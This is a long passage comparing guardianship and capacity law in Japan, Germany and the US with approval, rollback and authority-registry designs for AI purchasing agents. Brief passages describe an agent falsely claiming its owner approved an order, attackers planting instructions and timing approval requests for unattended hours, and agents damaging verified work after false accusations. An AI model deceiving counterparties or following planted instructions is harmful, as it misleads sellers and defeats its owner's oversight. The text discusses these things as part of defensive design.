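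*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several newer systems that keep better track of what has already left the computer. Cordon lets an agent work on a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task has been checked. AgentRewind restores the agent's memory and working environment to the same moment, and tells the agent about the earlier attempt so it can avoid repeating the mistake. Planarian combines snapshots of local files with recorded steps for offsetting changes made elsewhere.

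Restoring an agent without a record of its outside effects can cause it to repeat them. If the program returns the agent to a point before it ordered the chairs, the agent no longer knows about the order and may place it again. The same can happen when the seller accepts the order but the confirmation never arrives, because the agent concludes that the order failed. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests that measures recovery separately from skill at the task, found severe duplication of this kind. An agent that is good at buying chairs may still be unable to find out whether it has already bought them. Giving each order a number that the seller recognises on a second attempt would prevent the duplicate.

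*EvoUndo* (2026) found that language models could write dependable recovery programs for agents that modify their own supporting software, provided that the language for describing the recovery matched the structure of what had to be restored. The experiments took place in isolated test environments, where recovery did not require a supplier's agreement.

### Undoing too much

Restoring the earlier state can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with a file that an agent edited and a colleague then changed in a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

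They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

Japanese law can also undo too much. Suppose a woman under curatorship sells land without her curator's consent, and the buyer resells it to a family that doesn't know this. The code protects later buyers who acted in good faith and without negligence if the seller cancels because of a mistake or fraud, but not if she cancels because of limited capacity, so the family may lose the land. The rule puts this risk on the family to protect the ward. A shop has no comparable reason to let the rollback of an agent's actions erase an afternoon of a colleague's work.

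Whether an action is reversible can depend on details its name does not reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then restored them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox recovered text typed in a simple box, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed in a more elaborate editor. A rule that classes "close tab" as reversible would therefore be right for some combinations of website and browser and wrong for others.

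Agents may also undo things that were correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that when users falsely accused agents of a mistake, the agents damaged good work while trying to fix it. One remedy required the agent to find new, independently checkable evidence before rolling back or deleting verified work. Across two models, this lowered the study's overall score from 31.95 to 12.59 (lower is better). Another remedy blocked the next irreversible action after the system detected a failure, which reduced two measures of later damage by about 74 percent.

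Under Japanese law, only the ward's side can cancel, and an agent's power to undo needs a similar limit. If a supplier emails the shop to complain that an order was a mistake, the agent should not cancel it on that basis, because the supplier may have found a customer who pays more.

### Debts, goods and messages

The 17-year-old's obligation to pay 12,600 euros exists only because the law recognises it, so her parents can end it by cancelling the order in a letter, even if the seller disagrees. The chairs must still be transported back to the seller. The rule on remaining enrichment applies when a full return is impossible.

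Software has almost the opposite strengths. It can restore a damaged file exactly, which a parent's declaration cannot do. But if the shop's program deletes the chair order from its own database, the shop still owes the money. The seller has the deposit and a copy of the order.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the person or firm undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The chair order fails the second condition because the seller has to return the deposit, and the third because the seller has read the order and may have started packing.

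For such actions, the owner can at best offset the effect with a compensating action, which doesn't erase what happened. A refund, for example, offsets a payment, but both remain on the bank statement. *POLAR* (2026) traces compensating actions to a 1987 method for long database transactions and describes two systems that apply them to agents. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. If the task failed after the shop's agent had rented storage, ordered the chairs and paid the deposit, the agent would ask for the deposit back, then cancel the order, then give up the storage. STRATUS records everything its agents do and has a separate agent undo a batch of actions if a measure of severity gets worse.

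These plans depend on other people. The refund may be 4,000 euros instead of 5,400, or the seller may not answer until Monday. POLAR therefore searches for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it doesn't find an adequate one. The tested version, however, did not simulate the complete situation after the action, so a way to undo it that looks workable beforehand may fail.

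An email cannot be undone or fully offset once someone has read it. Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying the email for up to 30 seconds, and agents can use a longer delay. If the shop's agent holds its outgoing emails until five o'clock, the owner has until then to stop one that promises a customer free delivery for life. This turns "act now, undo later" back into a form of "hold", except that the email is sent unless the owner objects.

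For actions that cannot wait, Patil and colleagues proposed damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm the agent can do. GoEx gave the agent access only to the services needed for the user's request. An agent asked to send a Slack message, for example, got no access to the bank. GoEx chose the services by searching the request for their names. This method was crude, because a request to "tell the bank on Slack that we'll be late" mentions both services and could give the agent access to the bank as well.

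How much confinement an agent needs depends on how many of its tools have irreversible effects. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools and classed 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. These ratings are drafts written with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, he agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings and thought most of the others were too low.

Making more actions reversible may also eliminate fewer approval requests than expected. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded sessions of AI agents under a policy that required approval before any action that was not exactly restorable. In 1,209 ordinary sessions, the policy would have produced 1,904 approval requests. Saving a copy before certain file edits, to make them restorable, removed one of those requests. It removed 14 in sessions where attackers had planted instructions. The agents tested mostly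 handled tasks such as bookings and customer service. Programming agents, which routinely edit files, might benefit much more.

### Correcting an error without a guardian

American law gives some people a right to undo an electronic transaction even if they have full legal capacity. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that 49 states have enacted. Section 10(2) covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system. Suppose a woman orders from an online shop and types 100 mugs instead of one, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can avoid the purchase if she meets these conditions:

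1. She promptly tells the seller about the error and that she did not intend to be bound.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return the mugs, or destroys them if the seller tells her to.
3. She has not used the mugs or had any other benefit from them.

The third condition is much harsher than the Japanese rule on remaining enrichment. A customer who has resold some of the mugs can no longer cancel, whereas a Japanese ward who has resold 100 chairs and wasted the money still can. The American rule is meant to correct a slip by someone the law treats as competent, so it doesn't need to protect her from her later decisions about the goods.

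Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply section 10(2) to companies that provide shopping agents. They suggest that if such an agent bought 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the customer could reverse the purchase unless the provider had given her a way to prevent or correct the error. The provider could not exclude this right in its terms. But the section covers errors made by an individual, and here the agent made the error. The seller may also have had an adequate confirmation page, which the agent clicked through. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the implications are complex and largely untested.

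They advise providers, however courts settle this, to show the customer each order before it becomes final and let her correct it. If she sees the order and does nothing, the provider can argue that she has ratified it.

The section would probably not help the shop with its 400 chairs. If a company runs the shop, the buyer is not an individual, and in any case the shop's own agent placed the order. The owner would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less generous than guardianship law. Under the German code (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), someone who made a mistake must cancel without undue delay after discovering it and compensate the other party for relying on the declaration, unless that party knew or should have known of the mistake. A Japanese ward has five years to cancel and pays no such compensation. Japanese law also generally bars people from cancelling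 for their own mistake if they were grossly negligent, and a court might find that an owner was grossly negligent in giving an agent a payment card with no limit.

It is also doubtful whether the order was a mistake in the legal sense. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a seller avoid the sale of a laptop after faulty software had changed its price on the seller's website from the 2,650 euros a person had chosen to 245. Here the agent, rather than anyone at the shop, decided on 400 chairs and transmitted that number correctly, which looks more like a bad decision than a slip.

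American law has a similar difficulty. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. She may be able to escape the contract if the hotel had reason to know of the mistake, for example because the booking mentioned the Texas conference. But she can do so only if she does not bear the risk of the mistake, and a court might find that anyone who uses an agent known to make errors bears that risk.

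### When asking first is worth the cost

The choice between approval beforehand and review afterwards is partly a question of cost. The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an action is bad.
- *L* is the loss that a bad action causes if nobody catches it.
- *q* is the share of bad actions that review beforehand stops.
- *d* is the share of bad actions that review afterwards finds.
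- *r* is the share of the loss that the owner then recovers.

Without any review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. Asking first reduces it to *pL*(1 − *q*), and reviewing afterwards reduces it to *pL*(1 − *dr*). Asking first is therefore better when

*pL*(*q* − *dr*) > extra cost of asking first, per action.

Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's large orders are bad and that each bad order costs the shop its 5,400-euro deposit. The owner stops half of them when asked beforehand. Reviewing afterwards finds 80 percent, and the shop then recovers half of the money. The result is

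0.01 × 5,400 × (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 5.40 euros.

Asking first is worth it if it costs less than 5.40 euros more per order than reviewing afterwards. If the owner's time is worth 40 euros an hour, 5.40 euros covers about eight minutes, which is plenty of time to read an order for 400 chairs. The cost of asking should also include any loss from delay, such as a discount that expires before the owner answers. For a 20-euro toner order, the same percentages give 2 cents, or less than two seconds of the owner's time.

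The result depends heavily on *r*. If the agent leaks a customer list and the damage is also 5,400 euros, the shop can recover nothing, and asking first is worth up to 27 euros. If the agent damages a file that a backup can restore completely, *q* − *dr* is negative, because the owner finds more of the errors by looking at the finished file. Reviewing afterwards is then better even if asking first costs nothing extra.

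The owner can also combine prior approval with later review. If the two reviews catch errors independently, the expected loss per large order falls to 16.20 euros, compared with 27 euros for prior approval alone and 32.40 euros for later review alone. The reviews may not be independent, since an owner who overlooked a zero in the morning may overlook it again in the evening.

Averaging also gives a single loss of 540,000 euros the same weight as a hundred losses of 5,400 euros, although the single loss would close the shop. For actions that could cause such a loss, a hard limit is safer than either kind of review. The owner's *q* also probably falls as requests pile up.

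## What the other party can know and demand

A seller who receives an order for 400 chairs usually cannot tell whether the buyer needed someone's consent to place it, because a ward's limits depend on a date of birth or a court order, and an AI agent's limits are stored in its owner's settings. If the ward's parents cancel the order, the seller may have packed, shipped and taken back the chairs for nothing. Civil law gives sellers some ways to find out about a ward's limits, force a decision or back out.

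### Registers with restricted access

An identity card shows a customer's age, but not whether a court has placed the customer under curatorship. Before the reform of 2000, Japanese authorities published declarations of incompetency and entered them in the family register, where they could come to light whenever a relative needed a copy. Because of the stigma, the reform moved this information to a separate guardianship register. The ward, the guardian, close relatives and some officials can get a certificate from it. A seller can only ask the customer to bring one, and people who are not on the register can get a certificate confirming that. Few customers would get a certificate to buy furniture, and many older ones would be insulted by the request.

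Other countries have different disclosure rules. In Switzerland, anyone with a credible interest can ask the adult protection authority whether a measure exists and what its effects are. French officials note a curatorship or guardianship in the margin of the person's birth certificate, and two months later it applies even to dealings with people who didn't know about it. Germany has no public register. The guardian carries a certificate of appointment, and the court can issue a second version that leaves out some of the powers. A guardian ending a lease can then prove that power to the landlord without revealing who decides about the ward's medical treatment.

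Certificates will matter more in Japan once the 2026 act takes effect, because an assistant will have only the powers that the court has granted. 渡邉 warns banks that they will no longer be able to accept a withdrawal merely because the customer's assistant asks for it. The clerk will have to check which acts the court's orders cover and keep a copy. Some customers will have both an assistant and a guardian they chose by contract while they were well, each with separate powers, so the clerk will also have to ask which power the visitor is using. 渡邉 suggests requiring guardians chosen by contract to show a certificate issued within the past three months. Even a recent certificate may be out of date, since a court could have changed the powers after it was issued.

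### The right to demand a decision

A seller who discovers the limit only after the sale may not want to wait years to find out whether the ward will cancel. Article 20 of Japan's Civil Code, as translated by the Ministry of Justice, lets the seller demand a definite answer and set a deadline of at least one month. In Germany, a minor's parents have two weeks from the day they receive the demand. If the recipient doesn't answer, the effect depends on the country and on who received the demand.

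| Who receives the demand | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Japan: a former ward who now has full capacity | The act counts as ratified |
| Japan: a parent, guardian, curator or assistant with authority over the act | The act counts as ratified |
| Japan: the same people, if ratifying requires a special formality | The act counts as cancelled |
| Japan: a ward under curatorship, told to get the curator's approval | The act counts as cancelled |
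| Germany: a minor's parents | The parents count as having refused |

One example of a special formality is the consent of a court-appointed supervisor who oversees a minor's guardian. In Japan, a demand sent to a minor has no effect because the law treats minors as unable to receive it.

If the parents don't answer the seller's letter, the contract usually keeps the legal status it already had. A Japanese minor's contract stays binding, and a German minor's contract never takes effect.

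The rule is different for a Japanese ward under curatorship, whose silence ends a contract that was valid until then. She cannot ratify it alone, and she may have stayed silent only because she was afraid to show the other party's letter to her curator. If silence counted as approval, a dishonest salesman could make his contract final by writing to the person the law protects from him.

The 2026 act keeps this rule for people who need an assistant's consent. 渡邉 points out that sending such a customer a demand will end a bank's uncertainty but may well lose it the transaction. He recommends collecting the assistant's written consent beforehand and sending a demand only in exceptional cases.

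Under section 108 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a seller can lose a binding contract with a minor by asking the parents to approve it, because the request cancels any answer they have already given their child. Suppose the parents tell their daughter on Monday that she can keep the motorcycle she bought, which makes the contract binding. If the dealer writes to them on Tuesday to make sure, they have two weeks to decide again, and if they don't reply, the sale is off.

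A demand must also be made to someone who can receive it. Under the 2026 act, some people who constantly lack judgement will have no representative with that power. The act therefore lets the sender ask the family court to appoint a special representative to receive the notice. The sender pays the expected cost in advance. According to 渡邉, a bank that wanted to call in a loan from such a customer used to have no way to proceed, because it had no right to apply for a guardian.

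### When an approval request times out

A permission system also needs a rule for unanswered requests. If the shop's agent requests approval to order 400 chairs on a Saturday evening and the owner does not check the phone until Monday, the agent can keep waiting, drop the order or place it.

The German default suits an action that the program is holding, because the order has had no effect yet and silence keeps it that way. The Japanese default for guardians suits an action that has already taken effect and is easy to undo. If the agent has rearranged the shop's price list and asks whether to keep the new version, the owner's silence can reasonably count as a yes after a while. But a Japanese guardian has at least a month to answer a formal demand, whereas a phone notification may disappear under others within an hour, and silence from an owner who never saw the request is not acceptance.

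Money makes the choice harder, because dropping a good order also costs something. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered request is bad, *L* the loss if the program carries out a bad one, and *G* the cost of not carrying out a good one in time. Going ahead without an answer is better on average only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*G*.

The invented figures given earlier for large orders were a 1 percent chance of losing 5,400 euros. With those figures, going ahead is better only if missing a good order costs the shop more than about 55 euros. Waiting until Monday costs less than that for most orders, but more for an order from a hotel that opens on Sunday.

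The formula treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose when to ask. If silence counts as approval, the attacker will send the request when nobody is likely to answer, such as at night on a public holiday. Silence should therefore count as refusal for payments, messages to outsiders and password changes, even where going ahead would be better on average.

Refusal can also cause harm. If the shop's contract for storage space renews for a year unless someone gives notice by Friday, an unanswered request to send the notice will cost the shop a year's rent. Requests with a deadline should go to a second person before they expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar for when agents send more requests than their limit allows. The system would require a second approver or narrow what the agents may do. The paper warns, though, that wrongly narrowing an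 agent's powers can put the principal in breach of a contract.

Late answers also need a rule. German parents cannot approve a contract once the two weeks are over. Likewise, an owner who taps "approve" on Monday may be approving a price that expired on Sunday, so the agent should have to ask again. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an approval cover only the exact act the approver saw.

A seller who writes to the shop to check an order for 400 chairs may get a confirmation from the agent that placed it, because the agent reads the shop's mail. This resembles sending the demand to the ward instead of the guardian. The owner should give regular suppliers a phone number or an address that the agent cannot use, and suppliers should confirm unusual orders only there.

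### Withdrawing from the contract

German law also lets a seller who did not know the buyer was a minor withdraw from the contract until the parents approve it (section 109). The seller can do this by telling the minor. A seller who did know has to wait for the parents' decision, unless the minor falsely claimed to have their consent and the seller did not know the claim was false.

Japanese law gives the seller no such right against a ward, only the right to demand an answer.

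The German rule would be easy to copy for AI agents, since suppliers could include it in their terms without any new law. A supplier who learns that an order still needs the owner's approval could withdraw until the owner gives it, rather than hold goods for a buyer who may never confirm.

### Wards who deceive the seller

In Japan, a ward who tricks the other party into believing that she has full capacity loses the right to cancel. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that silence alone is not trickery, but that it can count as trickery if the ward's other words or conduct strengthen the mistaken belief. The ward must also have meant to create that belief. 額田 notes that in face-to-face dealings courts look at signs of wealth or status, such as a claim to have substantial assets or a business card naming the ward as a director of an association.

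These signs are missing online. Guidance from Japan's economy ministry suggests that a minor does not lose her protection just by clicking "yes" when a website asks if she is an adult. The website has to warn her properly and make lying harder than ticking a box.

German law has no equivalent of the Japanese rule. A 17-year-old who shows a forged identity card is still not bound by the contract. The seller can withdraw, and may have a claim for damages if the minor was mature enough to understand what she was doing. Under Swiss law, a ward who misleads others about capacity is not bound either, but has to compensate them for their loss.

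An AI agent can also give a seller false information. It may write "my owner has approved this order" because messages like that usually get orders accepted, or because an attacker told it to. The Japanese test depends on what the ward intended, so it would be hard to apply to a language model. A seller is better off ignoring the agent's statements about its authority and asking for proof the agent cannot make up.

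### The man at the cash machine

In December 2010, the Tokyo High Court decided a case in which the ward had dealt only with a machine. He was the man, discussed earlier in connection with wasted money, who secretly took back his bank card and withdrew more than 4 million yen. He had worked for the same company since leaving school in 1975. The company rehired him after he retired in 2007, and the account held his retirement money and part of his new wages. A family court had placed him under curatorship that year at the request of his son, who lived with him and became his curator.

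When he cancelled the withdrawals, the bank relied on its standard terms, which excluded its liability for losses that arose before a customer reported a curatorship in writing.

The trial court refused to apply the terms to people of limited capacity because it thought the terms made their right to cancel practically worthless. It also found it contradictory to require a report from someone whose judgement another court had found markedly insufficient. Finally, it found that the man had not deceived the bank, since he had only operated a machine.

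The High Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that a curator's power to consent offers no protection at a cash machine unless the bank knows about it and can block the card, and held that the reporting duty binds customers whether or not they know of it. The Supreme Court turned down the man's appeal. 額田, who represented the bank, reads this as approval of only the result in this case and warns banks not to rely on it too heavily. A district court in Hiroshima prefecture upheld similar terms in 2019.

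Several scholars have criticised the decision. Most lawyers regard the rules on cancellation as mandatory, which would mean a bank cannot set them aside in its terms. The decision also makes the ward bear the consequences of the curator's failure to send a letter, and scholars disagree about whether a curator without power to represent the ward may send it. 額田 himself had doubted in a 2000 book that such terms would hold up, but changed his mind after having to rely on them in court.

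He goes further than the High Court on deception. He argues that using a cash machine takes some memory and understanding and that the bank has no chance to ask questions, so a ward who knows about the curatorship and uses the machine anyway has acted in bad faith. This would remove the protection from nearly everything a ward buys online, since every web shop is automated in the same way.

額田's practical suggestion is better. The ward, the curator and the bank would agree on an amount the ward can withdraw freely, based on his income and habits, and the bank would pay out more only with the curator's consent. The limit would apply at withdrawal, so nobody would have to cancel anything afterwards.

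The High Court's argument is stronger for AI agents than it was for the man, because the shop's owner chose the agent's limits, knows them and can easily tell the supplier about them. But as 額田 spells out, the court's reasoning holds only if reporting does not leave the customer worse off than the protection requires. A 2009 survey by the Japanese bar federation found that some banks froze accounts after receiving such a report. If suppliers refused every agent with a spending limit, owners would stop mentioning the limits.

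### A registry that shows an agent's limits

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way for sellers to check an agent's limits before they accept an order. Their registry belongs to a larger plan for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that humans own and AI systems run. It relies on a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A purchase would go roughly like this:

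1. A human owner registers the corporation. The registry records the owner and the public keys of the AI systems that manage it.
2. The managing system gives a purchasing agent a narrower permission, which the registry publishes. It might cover only furniture, obligations of up to 10,000 euros and one market, and end on a fixed date.
3. The agent sends the seller an order together with a credential signed with its private key.
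4. The seller's program checks the signature against the registry and compares the order with the permission. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take a fraction of a second.
5. If the order exceeds the permission, the check fails, as a card payment does when it goes over the limit.

An 18,000-euro order for chairs would fail at the last step, and the seller would know why. A government could let an ordinary shop register its purchasing agent in the same way, because the method does not depend on the AI-run corporation.

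The registry would not stop an agent from splitting the order. Each of 19 orders for 990 euros or less is within the limit of 10,000, and a seller who only reads the registry cannot see what the agent has bought elsewhere. A card company can enforce a total because every payment passes through it. To do the same, the registry would have to record each commitment as the agent makes it, and would then hold a complete list of the shop's purchases.

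### What exists and what is still a proposal

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built this registry, but its parts are familiar. Web browsers check signed certificates billions of times a day to verify that websites are genuine, and programmers use access tokens limited to certain data and actions. The table compares the main devices.

| Device | What a seller can learn from it | Status in late 2026 |
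|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Which website or server is at the other end | In everyday use |
| Company system for agent identities, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Little, since firms use it mainly to manage their own agents | On the market |
| Signed payment mandate | The buyer's limits for one purchase | Published standard |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | That a system exists and who provides it | Required by law, but only for a narrow class of systems |
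| Public registry of permissions | What this agent may agree to | Proposed |
| Registration with a bond | That money is set aside for damage | Proposed |

*Law at the Speed of AI* surveys digital identity schemes for people in Australia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, the United States and the EU, and finds that none in force covers AI agents. The EU's digital identity wallet comes closest, because it can hold a verified statement that one person may act for another. A Vietnamese bill presented in October 2026 would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner, and the US standards institute NIST has begun work on identity and authorisation for AI agents.

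The survey also describes rival plans. The law professor Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration. The lowest gives the agent an identifier, the middle one also records the agent's function, its access to data and the firm responsible for it, and the highest adds the bond. Avishka Wickramaratna's "registered AI entities" would carry a list of spending limits, borrowing restrictions and an expiry date. A seller of chairs would find Wickramaratna's list more useful than a bare identifier, which shows that an AI agent placed the order but not whether it was allowed to.

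A seller with 400 unsold chairs has little reason to look for a limit that would stop a sale. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require businesses to check for such limits, and suggest making those that don't jointly liable. They also consider a lighter version that would cover only finance, health care and critical infrastructure. That seems a better start, because under the broader rule even a furniture maker with five employees would have to connect its order system to the registry before it could safely sell to anyone's agent.

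### Privacy for the principal

An AI agent suffers no stigma from a spending limit, so the reasons for restricting access to a guardianship register do not apply to it. But its owner has commercial reasons to keep its permissions private. If the registry shows that a shop's agent may spend up to 10,000 euros on furniture, a seller who would have accepted 7,000 may ask for 9,900. Competitors could also see which goods the shop plans to buy and in which markets.

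The registry could answer only yes or no when asked about a particular order. This is close to the German certificate that leaves out powers the landlord doesn't need to see. But a seller could work out the limit by asking about different amounts. By halving the range each time, the seller could find a limit between 1 and 10,000 euros, to the exact euro, in at most 14 questions. To prevent this, the registry would have to answer only about offers that the seller has signed and is bound by, or limit the number of questions.

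Arbel and colleagues would also let the owner's name stay hidden from the seller in ordinary purchases, as a cardholder's identity can stay with the bank, though investigators could still trace the owner. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give reasons for disclosing the name. A seller needs to know who will pay and whether they can. In their example, bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant might gladly accept a booking from a regular customer's agent and refuse one from a reseller's, but it can't tell them apart if neither agent names its principal. Hiding the name works well when a purchase is paid in full by card, but the seller of the chairs is giving the shop 12,600 euros of credit and has good reason to insist on knowing the owner's name.

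### Apparent authority

Agency law has long protected sellers who cannot see an agent's limits. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal who makes it look as if someone may act for them is bound when another party reasonably relies on that appearance. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee with the title of vice president of operations, a matching business card and the company's purchase orders. A seller can hold the company to a large contract with this employee even if the company had privately forbidden the employee to sign it.

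The impression of authority must come from the principal. An employee does not acquire authority by claiming to be in charge of purchasing, and neither would an AI agent. But the shop's owner gave the agent the shop's email address and payment card. A seller who received an order from that address and a deposit from that card could argue that the owner had made the agent look authorised, whatever limit the owner had entered in the settings.

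German law has rules on how such an impression ends. If the owner tells suppliers that someone handles the shop's furniture orders, the suppliers can rely on that person's authority until the owner withdraws the announcement in the same way. A written authorisation that the supplier has seen stays effective until the owner gets it back or has it declared void. Neither rule protects a supplier who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended. An owner who reduces an agent's permissions should therefore change the settings and also write to the suppliers.

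Capacity law often gives the opposite result. If a 17-year-old buys 400 chairs for herself, her parents can refuse to approve the purchase, even if she looked thirty and the seller asked the right questions. But if a shop sends her to buy the chairs in its name, the shop is bound, because under section 165 of the German Civil Code an agent's limited capacity does not affect the contract. The law protects her from her own bad bargains, but the shop owner chose to send her and needs no such protection. In this respect, an AI agent is like the girl buying for the shop.

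If apparent authority does not bind the principal, the seller can normally hold the agent liable. German law makes someone who acts without authority perform the contract or pay damages, and Riedl and Desai describe a similar liability in American law. A minor in Germany is exempt unless her parents consented to her acting as an agent. An AI agent has no money, so a seller who cannot establish apparent authority may have nobody to sue. This gives courts a reason to look closely at what the owner did to make the order seem genuine.

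Courts unwilling to apply the rule to software could reach much the same result by treating the order as the owner's own act.

A public registry would change what counts as reasonable reliance. A US federal court held in 2011 that outsiders generally need not investigate an agent's authority unless something looks suspicious. That rule is fair when investigating means making phone calls and getting copies of board resolutions. But if a seller could check the registry for the shop's 10,000-euro limit in a fraction of a second and accepted the order for 18,000 euros anyway, the owner would have a good argument that the seller had relied on appearances at its own risk.

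## Guardians and human approvers, their duties and failures

Requiring a guardian's consent protects a ward only if the guardian is honest and pays attention. Guardians control other people's money, often for years, and many wards couldn't notice a theft or complain about it. Civil codes therefore restrict guardians as well as wards. The owner of an AI agent similarly depends on the people and programs that approve its actions, although the main danger there is inattention rather than theft.

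### Care, wishes and the first month

A Japanese guardian must manage the ward's affairs with the care of a good manager, the standard that the Civil Code sets for anyone who handles business for someone else. Curators and assistants have the same duty. Parents are held to a lower standard and need only take the care they would take for their own benefit (Article 827, Ministry of Justice translation). Unlike a guardian, a father who never compares interest rates on his own savings may neglect his daughter's in the same way.

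Guardians of adults must also respect the ward's wishes. Suppose a widow with dementia wants to spend 8,000 yen a week on a taxi to the neighbourhood where she used to live, and can afford it. Her guardian may think the trips pointless because she forgets them by evening, but his job is not to save as much as possible for her heirs. A court can enforce this duty only if it learns what she wanted. Since April 2025, family courts throughout Japan have used a common report form with new questions about personal care and about how guardians check the ward's wishes, according to the Supreme Court's *裁判所における取組の状況等について* (2025).

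The code is strictest about the start of a guardianship. A new guardian has one month to search for the ward's assets and draw up an inventory, and may do only what is urgent until it is complete. If the court has appointed a supervisor, the supervisor must be present for the inventory, and the guardian must first disclose any debts between guardian and ward. A guardian who knows that the ward owes him money and doesn't disclose it loses the claim. The guardian must also estimate what the ward will need each year for living costs and care, and give a final account within two months of leaving the post.

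An agent's owner could follow almost the same steps as a guardian in the first month. Somebody would list the mailboxes, payment cards, files and customer records the agent can reach, and the agent would only prepare drafts until the list was complete. Making the list might turn up a forgotten card in an old supplier account.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose a man dies and leaves his estate to his wife and their two minor children. If the mother divided the estate on the children's behalf, she would be negotiating with herself. Article 826 requires her to ask the family court for a special representative. Each child needs a separate one, because a larger share for one child means less for the other. The same rule covers guardians, and a curator with a conflict must ask for a temporary curator. If there is already a supervisor, the supervisor takes over for that act.

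Japanese courts judge conflicts of interest by the outward form of the act. If a mother borrows money in her own name and mortgages her son's land, she has a conflict even if she spends the money on his school fees. If she borrows in his name, she has none, even if she means to keep the money. The test is crude, but a bank can apply it without knowing her intentions.

The rule on self-dealing lets a ward cancel the guardian's purchase of the ward's property, whatever the price. Article 866 extends this to purchases of claims against the ward. Otherwise, a guardian could buy the ward's debt of a million yen from an impatient creditor for 600,000 yen and then collect the full amount from the ward.

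An approver of an AI agent's orders can also have conflicts of interest. The shop's owner might leave approvals to an employee whose brother sells furniture. A permission system could send orders placed with the brother's firm to the owner instead, if someone had recorded the relationship. Like the Japanese courts, the system would check only the parties to the transaction, so it would miss an employee who favours a friend.

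### Courts, supervisors and dismissal

A guardian needs the family court's permission to sell, let or mortgage the ward's home, or to end the lease on it. Curators and assistants with power to represent the ward need it too. The rule applies whatever the home is worth, yet a guardian without a supervisor may sell shares worth three times as much without asking the court. A home is harder to replace than shares, because a woman who leaves hospital after six months may never get back the flat where she knows the neighbours.

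An AI agent's most serious acts may also involve little money. Letting the shop's web address expire would save 15 euros but could cut off every customer who writes to it.

Courts can also appoint a supervisor, usually because the assets are large or complicated, because they expect a conflict of interest, or because a relative serving as guardian needs professional help. The guardian then needs the supervisor's consent to run a business for the ward and for most of the acts in Article 13, the same list that restricts a person under curatorship. The guardian's spouse, parents, children and siblings cannot be the supervisor.

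The court or the supervisor can demand a report at any time and examine the ward's finances. The court can dismiss a guardian for unlawful acts, grave misconduct or unfitness, and a dismissed guardian cannot be anyone's guardian again. The 2026 act also allows dismissal when the ward's interests particularly require it, for instance if an assistant manages the money but never visits the ward, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *改正後の補助人の解任事由及び報酬* (2026).

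### Theft by guardians in Japan

Japanese family courts report cases of misconduct by guardians to the Supreme Court. The figures below come from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *成年後見制度の現状* (2026) and, for professionals such as lawyers, from the Supreme Court's *後見人等による不正事例*.

| Year | Cases | Total losses (yen) | Cases involving professionals | Losses caused by professionals (yen) |
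|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 831 | 5.67 billion | 22 | 560 million |
| 2016 | 502 | 2.6 billion | 30 | 90 million |
| 2018 | 250 | 1.13 billion | 18 | 50 million |
| 2020 | 185 | 790 million | 30 | 150 million |
| 2022 | 191 | 750 million | 20 | 210 million |
| 2025 | 178 | Under 800 million | 26 | 160 million |

Cases fell by almost four fifths between 2014 and 2025, mostly before 2020. An Osaka Family Court newsletter, *後見センターだより（第37回）* (2023), attributes the fall to guardians now reporting to the court every year and to more wards having their savings in locked accounts.

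A locked account separates a ward's savings from spending money. The bank holds whatever the ward doesn't need for daily life and regularly transfers a fixed sum to an ordinary account. The guardian can spend that sum freely but cannot withdraw more without a written instruction from the court. Banks have offered this as a trust since 2012, and courts began tracking a version for ordinary deposits in 2018. By the end of 2024, guardians had opened about 30,600 trusts and 11,500 deposits of this kind.

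The timing fits, since the number of trusts rose about fivefold between 2014 and 2016 while cases fell by 40 percent. But courts also appoint relatives much less often than they once did, and relatives made up only 16.4 percent of new guardians in 2025. Relatives committed most of the reported thefts in 2014, so this shift alone would probably have reduced the total. The figures don't show how much each of the three causes contributed.

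Professionals have not improved in the same way. Their share of cases rose from 3 percent in 2014 to 15 percent in 2025, mainly because cases among everyone else fell. They also handle far more wards than before, so a steady number of cases may mean a lower rate of theft. In 2022 they were involved in a tenth of the cases but caused more than a quarter of the losses.

The statistics count a case in the year the family court finished dealing with it, which may be long after the theft. They omit thefts that nobody discovered. They also don't cover a guardian who steals nothing, and whose accounts may be perfect every year, but who refuses the widow her taxi or leaves her in a cheap care home while her savings grow.

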